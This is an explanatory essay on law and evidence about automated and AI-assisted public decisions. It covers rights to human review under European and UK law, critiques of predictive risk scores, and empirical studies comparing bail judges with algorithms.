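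Language models can write the reasons for a decision, which makes a human signature on it less informative. Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the state wanted to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. Claimants would still have a hearing, a human decision-maker and written reasons, but nobody can check a long transcript in five minutes, so the reasons might not be the referee's own.

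### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known version of the right. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a social benefit. Rijo lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. European data protection authorities read the article as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations, so Article 22 matters more for welfare than for policing.

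The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened these rules. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 might therefore apply to a public body that relies heavily on a score, even if an official makes the formal decision. In February 2025 the court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied.

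Changes to the GDPR were under discussion in late 2026 but were not yet law. Member states agreed on their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they had yet to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

The UK has moved away from the European approach. Since 5 February 2026 it has allowed significant automated decisions by default, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C of the UK GDPR gives the people affected safeguards, such as the right to obtain human intervention. Samiul Huq explains that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. A claimant refused by a machine can therefore demand human intervention under Article 22C, but one refused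 by an official who relied heavily on the machine must use other routes, such as an ordinary benefits appeal. This gives authorities a reason to describe their officials' involvement as meaningful.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). According to Crick's summary, overseers must be aware of the system's limits and of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Where appropriate, they must also be able to disregard, override or stop the system.

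These duties do not yet apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a new timetable for the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

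American law has no general equivalent, although Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in certain sentencing decisions.

### When a person has really taken part

Both the European and the British rules depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. Under the European authorities' guidelines, human involvement must be more than "a token review", so an official who approves every score does not take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Aziz Huq notes that the GDPR does not define what more is required. A reviewer might have to reconsider the whole decision, or only check that the machine worked properly.

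In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough, as Crick quotes it. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the machine's output. An official who sees only a risk score has no basis for disagreeing with it, and one who reads the machine's conclusion first may look only for facts that support it. Crick, who advises the UK government on science but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available.

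DWP's treatment of Universal Credit advances meets part of this test. The official does not know that the model referred the request, so the referral cannot sway the official's view of it. But for the same reason, the official cannot question why the model keeps sending older claimants for checks, so somebody else in the department has to do that.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also complains, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that technology companies can too easily pass liability to the bodies that use their systems. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026) reports that the committee wants an AI Bill requiring prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights and a duty to tell people when AI is in use. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners protested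 in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### The duty to inquire

Samiul Huq argues that English public law already fills part of the gap that Article 22C leaves. Huq bases the argument on a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils before the school year began. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools.

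Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not informed himself adequately because he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

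In Samiul Huq's view, an official who relies on an AI recommendation needs information about the system as well as the case. Suppose a council buys a fraud model that its developer tested on mortgage applicants, and uses it on people who claim housing support. An officer might know every fact about a claimant and still not know whether to trust the model's warning. The council would have to find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. The more it relied on the system, the more it would have to find out. An officer cannot test the model, so in practice the council would have to do so and tell its staff the results.

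Under this duty, courts leave the choice of inquiries mainly to the authority. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it had enough information, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because facts about the system become central once an authority relies on it heavily. If courts accept this, an official with good evidence that a system is reliable would have a lawful basis for following it, and the duty would not favour human judgment over the machine's.

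### The reply to a general right

Aziz Huq opposes a general right to a human decision. He limits his argument to high-volume predictions with plenty of past data, such as those in welfare and bail, and excludes most trials. He argues that a mistake in one case does not prove that the state wronged the person, since even criminal courts accept some risk of wrongful conviction. Instead, he judges a system by how many errors it makes overall. Human review may add more errors than it removes, and he cites several studies in which probation officers' overrides made predictions less accurate.

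People with bad claims can also appeal. Aziz Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to affect who appeals, and he doubts that reviewers can easily tell honest claimants from dishonest ones. In an invented example, a machine refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 100 people with good claims, 40 appeal and 60 do not. Of the 900 with bad claims, 90 appeal. If the reviewer judges 80 percent of each group correctly, 32 good claims and 18 bad ones succeed, and errors fall from 100 to 86. If the reviewer is right only 60 percent of the time, 24 good claims and 36 bad ones succeed, and errors rise to 112.

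Reviewers in this example must be correct about 69 percent of the time to reduce the number of errors. But if a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, they do more good than harm when they are correct more than 53 percent of the time. Aziz Huq's argument therefore depends on how accurate the reviewers are and how much worse it is to deny someone support than to pay someone who does not qualify.

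He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed data and must meet common industry standards. Agencies would audit the whole system and correct errors centrally. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the existing right has failed on all its grounds, and wants other legal mechanisms to protect human agency.

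An audit that improves next year's machine would not have helped Catherine Taylor get housing. Aziz Huq acknowledges that agencies may have financial reasons to leave their records uncorrected, and that individual reviews may help reveal wider problems. If so, agencies may not look for errors until someone complains. His argument is stronger against having a person make every initial decision than against letting people appeal to a person.

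### Whom people want to decide

Advocates and lawmakers have cited broad political support, among other things, to justify new human rights (Shany 2023). Public support for a right to a human decision is mixed. Sunstein and Reisch found people about equally divided between humans and algorithms, and an online survey of about 4,000 people by the legal scholars Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch produced a similar result. In that survey, described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, each participant received one of four scenarios and was randomly assigned a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker. Participants were told about cost, speed, accuracy and the data used, then chose whether to switch.

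Overall, 52.2 percent of participants chose the algorithm over a human. Most chose it for decisions about a coffee-shop gift card (56.4 percent) and a bank loan (58.4 percent), but 56 percent wanted a person to decide on a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. Accuracy had a larger effect than the stakes. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74 percent picked the more accurate one. Participants who knew nothing about accuracy mostly chose the human (65 percent). People also tended to keep whichever decision-maker they started with.

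None of the survey's scenarios involved jail or the loss of a benefit, and each choice affected only the person who made it, whereas a bail decision also affects potential victims. Respondents chose between two decision-makers, so the survey did not measure how many people would accept a machine's decision if they could appeal to a human.

These preferences may change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may in time call for AI to make government decisions. For now, public distrust can lead a government to abandon a machine that works. According to Aziz Huq, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to stop using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018. The city went back to relying on people's judgment, and it found defective pipes far less often.

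## The case against using predictions to decide at all

Both positions described so far assume that officials need a prediction, and they differ over who should make it. Some critics think officials should make certain public decisions without one, by applying a rule that everyone can read, treating everyone alike, or dealing with the problem that made a prediction seem necessary.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make this case in detail in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Robodebt falls outside this definition because it applied a fixed rule to past income. Kentucky's points scale is a borderline case. Wang and colleagues accept that their argument is weaker for systems that fit the definition less closely,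 for instance when a judge treats a score as one factor among several.

### Seven objections

Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important systems, and raised seven objections to each. The eight include COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

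An official can know what will happen without knowing what would prevent it. Suppose a college's model flags two students as likely to drop out. One is failing, and the other is moving to another city. Tutoring might keep the first student but would be wasted on the second. In court, a forecast that a defendant will miss a hearing steers judges towards jail or higher bail, although research that Wang and colleagues cite found that simple reminders reduce missed hearings. Higher bail may even make reoffending more likely. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) likewise proposes designing prediction systems around what officials do, not just accuracy.

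The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy decisions need only a forecast, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only to know if it will rain. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within a year. They calculated that giving the operations planned for the 10 percent of patients at highest risk of death to other patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four patients would have their surgery delayed for each futile operation avoided. In addition, the model predicts death rather than how much each patient would gain from the operation.

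Targets other than rearrest can also miss what an agency cares about. ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, predicted healthcare costs, but the aim was to find the people with the greatest healthcare needs. People who have trouble getting care cost less than their needs would suggest. The Allegheny tool predicts foster placements and repeat referrals because nobody has a record of all maltreatment. A malicious call from a neighbour can therefore count against a family.

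The data behind a tool may also not represent the people it is used on. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it, so its cut-offs lead to too much detention. Allegheny's data include families who use public services but not those who pay for private therapy.

Errors also fall unevenly across groups. If an event is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated tool generally cannot make false positives equally common in both. Developers often call their tools fair, but Wang and colleagues found that developers rarely say which definition of fairness they chose or why.

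To contest a score, a person needs to see the data, understand how the model used them, and reach someone who can correct a mistake. Providing all this costs money, which reduces the savings that made the machine attractive. A fault in the Allegheny tool once gave some families wrong scores, and they could not object because they did not know about the fault. Wang and colleagues judged that none of the eight systems gave people a satisfactory way to challenge a result.

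People also adapt to whatever a system rewards. One proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would gain the most years of life from a transplant. It would have given patients with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys, because they would have ranked higher if their kidneys failed while they were young. This concern contributed to the proposal's rejection.

The remaining objection is that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems, but in 34 of the 56 combinations of objection and system the evidence was partial or circumstantial, sometimes because the developers had disclosed little. They also chose important, well-documented systems rather than a random sample. Their survey shows that these problems are common, but not that every new system will have all of them.

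Wang and colleagues conclude that developers and agencies should have to justify a system before using it, and they offer 27 questions to guide that justification. The justification must be stronger when the state decides, the person has no alternative, and the result is a serious burden. A court that predicts who will offend therefore has much more to justify than a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday. The 2023 draft of their paper calls predictive optimization systems "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the 2024 journal version claims more narrowly that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

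### How predictable people's lives are

The best-known evidence on the limits of prediction comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest Sunstein discusses. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes how the organisers, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, gave researchers data on 4,242 families with children born in large American cities around 2000. For each family, there were 12,942 variables from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine.

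The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two concerned the child: school grades and "grit", a measure of perseverance. The others were eviction, material hardship, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Researchers could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept back the rest to test the predictions. They scored the 160 teams by *R*²:

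*R*² = 1 − (the model's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from guessing the average for everyone)

Perfect predictions score 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so the choice of method was probably not the main obstacle.

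A prediction with a low *R*² can be good enough for offering help and still be far too weak for imposing a serious burden. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, only 6 percent of families in the training data experienced eviction, and *R*² is hard to compare between rare and common events. Suppose a model correctly divides 1,000 such families into 100 with a 20 percent risk of eviction and 900 with a risk of about 4.4 percent. Its *R*² is only about 0.04. A council that offered rent support to the 100 would reach 20 of the 60 families who were going to be evicted. A housing agency that refused to house the same 100 would wrongly turn away 80 families who were not going to be evicted.

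Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study's data to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income (0.53) and whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63). But even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the complex models typically raised *R*² by only 0.06 over a single-variable model.

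Far more data did not solve the problem in the Netherlands. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used government records on about 6 million people. Their best model identified 64 percent of those who had a child, and only 55 percent of the people it predicted would have a child did. A fine-tuned language model did slightly worse.

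Other entrants used survey answers and had known outcomes for fewer than 1,400 people. The best survey model identified 66 percent of new parents, and 91 percent of the people it predicted would have a child did. Births were more common in the survey sample, which made the task easier, but the survey model also made smaller errors when both models predicted for the same people. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. Agencies may also gain more from asking people a relevant question than from collecting more records about them.

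These studies do not show how accurate predictions can be in a court or a benefits office. The American studies tested predictions six years ahead, but Cantrell and colleagues note that social services often predict over weeks or months, which is probably easier. The Dutch contest ran in 2024, and Cantrell and colleagues tested only established methods, so newer models may do better. In *Large language models predict cognition and education...*, language models made good predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, but the results may not hold for today's pupils.

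### Oversight that excuses a bad system

A government might respond to these objections by continuing to use the score and asking an official to catch its mistakes. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this makes matters worse. Of the 41 policies in the review that Crick cites, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. Green finds that most research counts against all three approaches.

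In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces this over-reliance but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust a model more even when it is wrong. The task is also inherently difficult, since governments adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to recognise its bad predictions. Green cites a partial exception in Allegheny, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Effective oversight therefore seems possible, but an agency cannot assume it will happen.

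Green also claims that ineffective oversight gives flawed systems a legitimacy they have not earned. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS but let judges consult it because the judges kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough for that use.

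Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the department's leaders and the technology companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

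Green would make agencies justify a system before they adopt it. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, agencies would ask how much discretion the decision requires and whether the model is trustworthy, meaning that it is transparent and that tests show it is accurate and fair enough for the stakes.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
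|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy model** | Machine decides, with little or no human involvement | People decide, unless research supports a role for the model |
| **Untrustworthy model** | People decide, unless research supports a role for the model | People decide alone |

Before having staff work with the model, the agency would have to show by experiment that they can oversee it as planned and that it improves their decisions. It could start with cheap laboratory tests on members of the public, then test the officials who would use the system. It would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. After launch, it could keep monitoring the officials. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council has discussed it publicly and approved it.

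This scheme allows full deference to a well-tested machine when a decision needs little discretion, but it does not let an agency adopt a doubtful model on the grounds that someone will check it. Democratic approval may be its weakest part. Defendants and benefit claimants are a minority of voters, and often an unpopular one, so a council might approve a system that treats them badly. Public pressure can also end a useful system, as it did with the pipe-finding tool in Flint.

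### Officials already predict

Officials who refuse to use a formula still make predictions. A judge who sets bail at $7,500 is guessing what the defendant will do, but usually nobody writes down the guess or checks how often such guesses are right. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, note that both human experts and algorithms predict life outcomes, and that these predictions often guide action. Wang and colleagues describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if no alternative would fix its flaws without causing other serious harm. Their objections therefore have to be tested against human decisions as well as algorithmic ones.

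Several of these objections apply about equally to human and machine predictions. If models with thousands of variables cannot predict which families will face eviction, a caseworker with a file is unlikely to know either, and Meehl's evidence suggests that the caseworker would usually do no better than a formula. The Fragile Families and Dutch contests did not compare the models with caseworkers, so they are evidence against confident prediction in general, not against machines in particular. The arithmetic of uneven errors also applies to a judge's predictions, although nobody can see the pattern without records. Judges, like models, learn about arrests but not about undetected crimes. Defendants can try to impress a judge by dressing well and showing remorse, just as they can adjust their answers to a questionnaire.

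A moral objection that Wang and colleagues draw from research by Moritz Hardt and Michael Kim also applies to human decision-makers. Hardt and Kim found that, in many fields, models were hardly more accurate than simpler ones based only on people's circumstances and not on their choices. A model that counts such circumstances against people may be unfair to them, but so may a judge who is harsher on a defendant for having no job or settled address.

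Two objections count more heavily against machines than against judges. The first is that a tool built on the wrong population repeats its error wherever agencies use it, while a judge's error affects only that judge's cases. Local testing can reveal the problem, so this is a reason to test a tool before adopting it and regularly afterwards, not to give up prediction. The second objection, that scores are hard to contest, is more serious. A defendant can answer a concern that a judge raises in court, but not a secret calculation from dozens of inputs. This is a strong objection to secret or very complex models, but a weak one to a twelve-question scale that a defence lawyer can add up by hand. Publishing the questions makes the scale easier to game, though defendants cannot change their past convictions.

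The objection about prevention is the strongest, because it does not depend on who makes the prediction. If reminders bring more defendants to court, a county should send them to all defendants before debating whether a judge or a formula should choose whom to jail.

The critics' alternatives need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues suggest public categories, lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, and reforms that reduce scarcity, though they doubt that lotteries suit bail. They praise American authorities for allocating the first COVID-19 vaccines by categories, such as age and occupation, that people could understand and debate. But age was one of the categories because it strongly predicted death from the disease. Public categories often contain a prediction, which officials make openly and about whole groups. Kentucky's list of charges that rule out automatic release can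 also be seen as a public prediction about groups of defendants.

Deciding without individual predictions also has drawbacks, which differ from one decision to another. DWP could choose entirely at random which requests for Universal Credit advances to check, which would stop the model from singling out older claimants. But by the department's own figures, it would need about 2.9 times as many checks to find the same number of fraudulent requests. Some people might find that acceptable, since a check typically delays an honest claimant by a day. If a county cannot investigate every call to its child-protection hotline, however, choosing at random would mean ignoring some reports of obvious danger, so someone has to judge which children are most at risk. The critics' doubts about accuracy then matter most when the county decides what to do next, because mistakenly offering help does much less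 harm than wrongly taking a child away.

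## Do machines predict better than judges in bail cases?

Bail judges already predict what defendants will do, so researchers can test whether a machine would predict it better, but their results conflict. In simulations with New York data, an algorithm did much better than the city's judges. In an experiment in Wisconsin, a widely used risk score did not improve decisions, and following it every time would probably have been worse than letting the judge decide without it.

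Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, call bail "a good test case" for machine learning. American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release a defendant, and each decision depends on a concrete prediction. By law, bail judges also have a narrower task than sentencing judges, who have to consider what an offender deserves. A bail defendant is still awaiting trial, so the main concerns are that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that states treat these risks differently. New York's statute focuses only on missed court dates, while Arizona and Iowa tell judges to consider both risks along with other factors.

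Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that predict missed court dates than in those that predict rearrests, which depend partly on policing.

### Missing outcomes and hidden aims

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes a machine hard to compare with a judge, because the machine would release some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done.

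Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, of whom 12 miss court, and jails the other 40, perhaps because of facts missing from the records, such as a plan to leave the state. If the jailed defendants' real risk was 40 percent, 16 of them would have missed court, and an algorithm that released all 100 would lead to 28 missed court dates. A researcher who assumed that the jailed defendants carried the same 20 percent risk as those released would expect only 20, which would make the algorithm look better than it is. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates which ignore unrecorded facts may be "badly biased".

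The element of chance in which judge a defendant gets can help estimate how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released. In New York City, defendants got whichever judge was sitting in that courtroom on that shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants like those in the example and releases 80, of whom 20 miss court. If the other 20 had also been released, anywhere from none to all of them might have missed court, so the total would have been between 20 and 40. The total should be about the same for the strict judge's 100 defendants if all were released. Of the 60 the strict judge did release, 12 missed court, so between 8 and 28 of the 40 in jail would have done so. Their risk was therefore between 20 and 70 percent. The range is wide, but it holds whatever private information the strict judge had.

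Random assignment does not reveal what a judge was trying to achieve. A judge might release a 19-year-old who is quite likely to miss court, because jail would do a teenager lasting harm. This looks like a bad prediction in the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is smaller in bail than in sentencing because the law limits what a bail judge may consider, although judges might not always keep to those limits.

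### The New York simulations

Kleinberg and colleagues used more than 500,000 cases that New York City judges decided between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm built many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It predicted missed court dates from case information that judges also had, excluding race and ethnicity. The researchers then ranked defendants by predicted risk and estimated what would have happened if the court had jailed those ranked highest.

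With the same number of people in jail, the algorithm would have cut crime, which here mainly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent. If the court had instead accepted as many missed dates as before, it could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people. A city could have either benefit in full or a mixture of the two. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the research, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, adds that other kinds of crime would have fallen by 11.1 percent with the same jail population. When the researchers kept the Black and Hispanic share of people jailed from exceeding their share of all defendants, missed court dates would still have fallen by 23.0 percent.

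The judges mainly struggled to tell risky defendants from very risky ones. They released people with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 percent risk. They also released about half of the riskiest 1 percent, a group that missed court 3.6 times as often as defendants in general. Strict judges jailed additional people from all levels of risk, including the lowest, rather than starting with the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

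Some of the judges' errors came from inconsistency, which Meehl's followers had also found in clinicians. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges, and it outperformed them, just as Goldberg's equations had outperformed the psychologists whose diagnoses they imitated. The judges' errors also depended on the current charge. Judges were most likely to release high-risk people when that charge was minor, a pattern Sunstein calls "current offense bias".

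Bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, are inconsistent too. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and 2025. Rulings on two similar cases matched 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did, which is close to guessing. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases with defendants aged 24 or under. The researchers did not examine what the defendants did afterward, so they cannot tell which magistrates predicted better.

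The Texas data also show a risk of relying on machines. Simple rules described most of each magistrate's decisions, but 2 to 33 percent fitted none of the rules that otherwise worked well. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of these exceptions. Every one came from a mistake in the data, a charge in another county, or a detail the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. A machine relying on the database would have had wrong or incomplete facts in all of these cases.

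### Could the judges have had good reasons?

The New York simulation depends on assumptions about the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and they checked that the gains would hold if judges cared about a defendant's job or marriage. But the economist Ashesh Rambachan points out that their comparison pools all the judges, which treats them as if they had the same aims and the same kind of private information.

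Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses the same data to examine judges one at a time. For each judge, he asks whether any combination of aims and private information could justify the decisions. If a judge's aims may depend on every fact in the record, the answer is always yes, so nobody can prove a mistake. Rambachan therefore assumes that only a few facts, such as race and age, can affect how much a judge minds jailing someone, and that other facts, such as earlier missed court dates, can matter only as evidence of risk.

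That assumption makes some decisions impossible to defend. In the earlier example, the 40 people whom the strict judge jailed had a risk of at most 70 percent. Suppose the judge also released a group of the same race and age but with worse records, and 75 percent of them missed court. The judge would then have jailed people who were less risky than those released. Private information cannot justify this, because the judge had already used it in deciding whom to jail and whom to release.

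Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report results for the 25 busiest judges, who decided 243,118 of the cases. At least five of these judges (20 percent) made systematic prediction mistakes. They treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike, which fits what Kleinberg and colleagues found. The true number could be higher because a judge passes the test if any imaginable combination of aims and information, even an unlikely one, would explain the decisions.

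The test could also fail a judge unfairly. A single parent may be more likely to miss court because of childcare, and a judge may be reluctant to jail a parent whatever the risk. If the data do not record who has children, releasing that parent will look like a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig reduce this danger by repeating the test with different assumptions about the judges' aims, but they cannot rule it out.

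Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges who failed the test. He scored each policy by a weighted average of missed court dates and jailing, assuming the worst about unobserved outcomes. Letting the algorithm decide only for defendants with very low or very high predicted risk was never worse than leaving the judges alone, and up to 20 percent better. Letting it decide every case ranged from better than the judges to 25 percent worse, depending on the weights, possibly because judges' private information is more useful in the middle of the range, where the recorded facts don't clearly indicate low or high risk.

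New York changed its bail law in 2019, so these results describe judges who worked under different rules from today's.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A simulation assumes that the court follows the algorithm's recommendations. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers run an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to see what happens when a court merely receives a score. The PSA scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines the scores and the flag with local policies and resources to produce a recommendation.

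At a first hearing in Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses mainly between a signature bond, which releases defendants on a written promise to return, and cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the commissioner received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. In every case the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or time in the area.

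*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. The table shows what happened to defendants who scored 5 for new crime.

| Decision | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
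| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no measurable effect on what defendants did. Across the whole trial, 28 percent of defendants were linked to new criminal activity when the commissioner had the score and 27 percent when the commissioner did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

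They offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County. Defendants scored as high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those scored as low risk. This evidence also has a selective labels problem, since it covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If commissioners kept the most worrying high scorers in jail, the high scorers they released would look safer than high scorers as a group.

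The other explanation is that bail made little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. According to the table, among 1,000 defendants with a score of 5, the printout led to cash bail instead of a signature bond for about 130. If 5 percent of those 130 responded, six or seven fewer people would get into trouble, which is less than 1 percent of the group. Even an excellent forecast of risk would have had little effect through bail decisions of this kind. Wang and colleagues argue that predicting what someone will do doesn't tell us how to prevent it.

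The trial therefore shows that giving commissioners the PSA did not improve results in Dane County, but it does not show whether the PSA predicts better than the commissioners do.

### The judge against the tool

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using interim data from 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the trial's cases. They call the commissioner "the judge". Because their data were incomplete, they describe the results as an illustration of their method, not the trial's final findings. These counts appear in an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

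| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Cases without the score | Cases with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| **Total** | | **943** | **948** |

Without the score, the judge's decision matched what the tool would have recommended in 659 of 943 cases, or 69.9 percent. With the score, it matched in 716 of 948, or 75.5 percent. The score therefore changed roughly one decision in 18. It mainly changed which defendants had to pay cash bail, since the judge set bail about as often without the score (25.2 percent of cases) as with it (25.6 percent).

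When the tool and the judge disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. The tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond in 195 of the 284 disagreements where the judge was not given the score, and in 162 of the 232 where the judge was.

To see whether the score made the judge more accurate, the researchers needed to count needless cash bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this directly, but random assignment should make the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond about the same in both groups. If more of these people get signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must be getting cash bail in that group.

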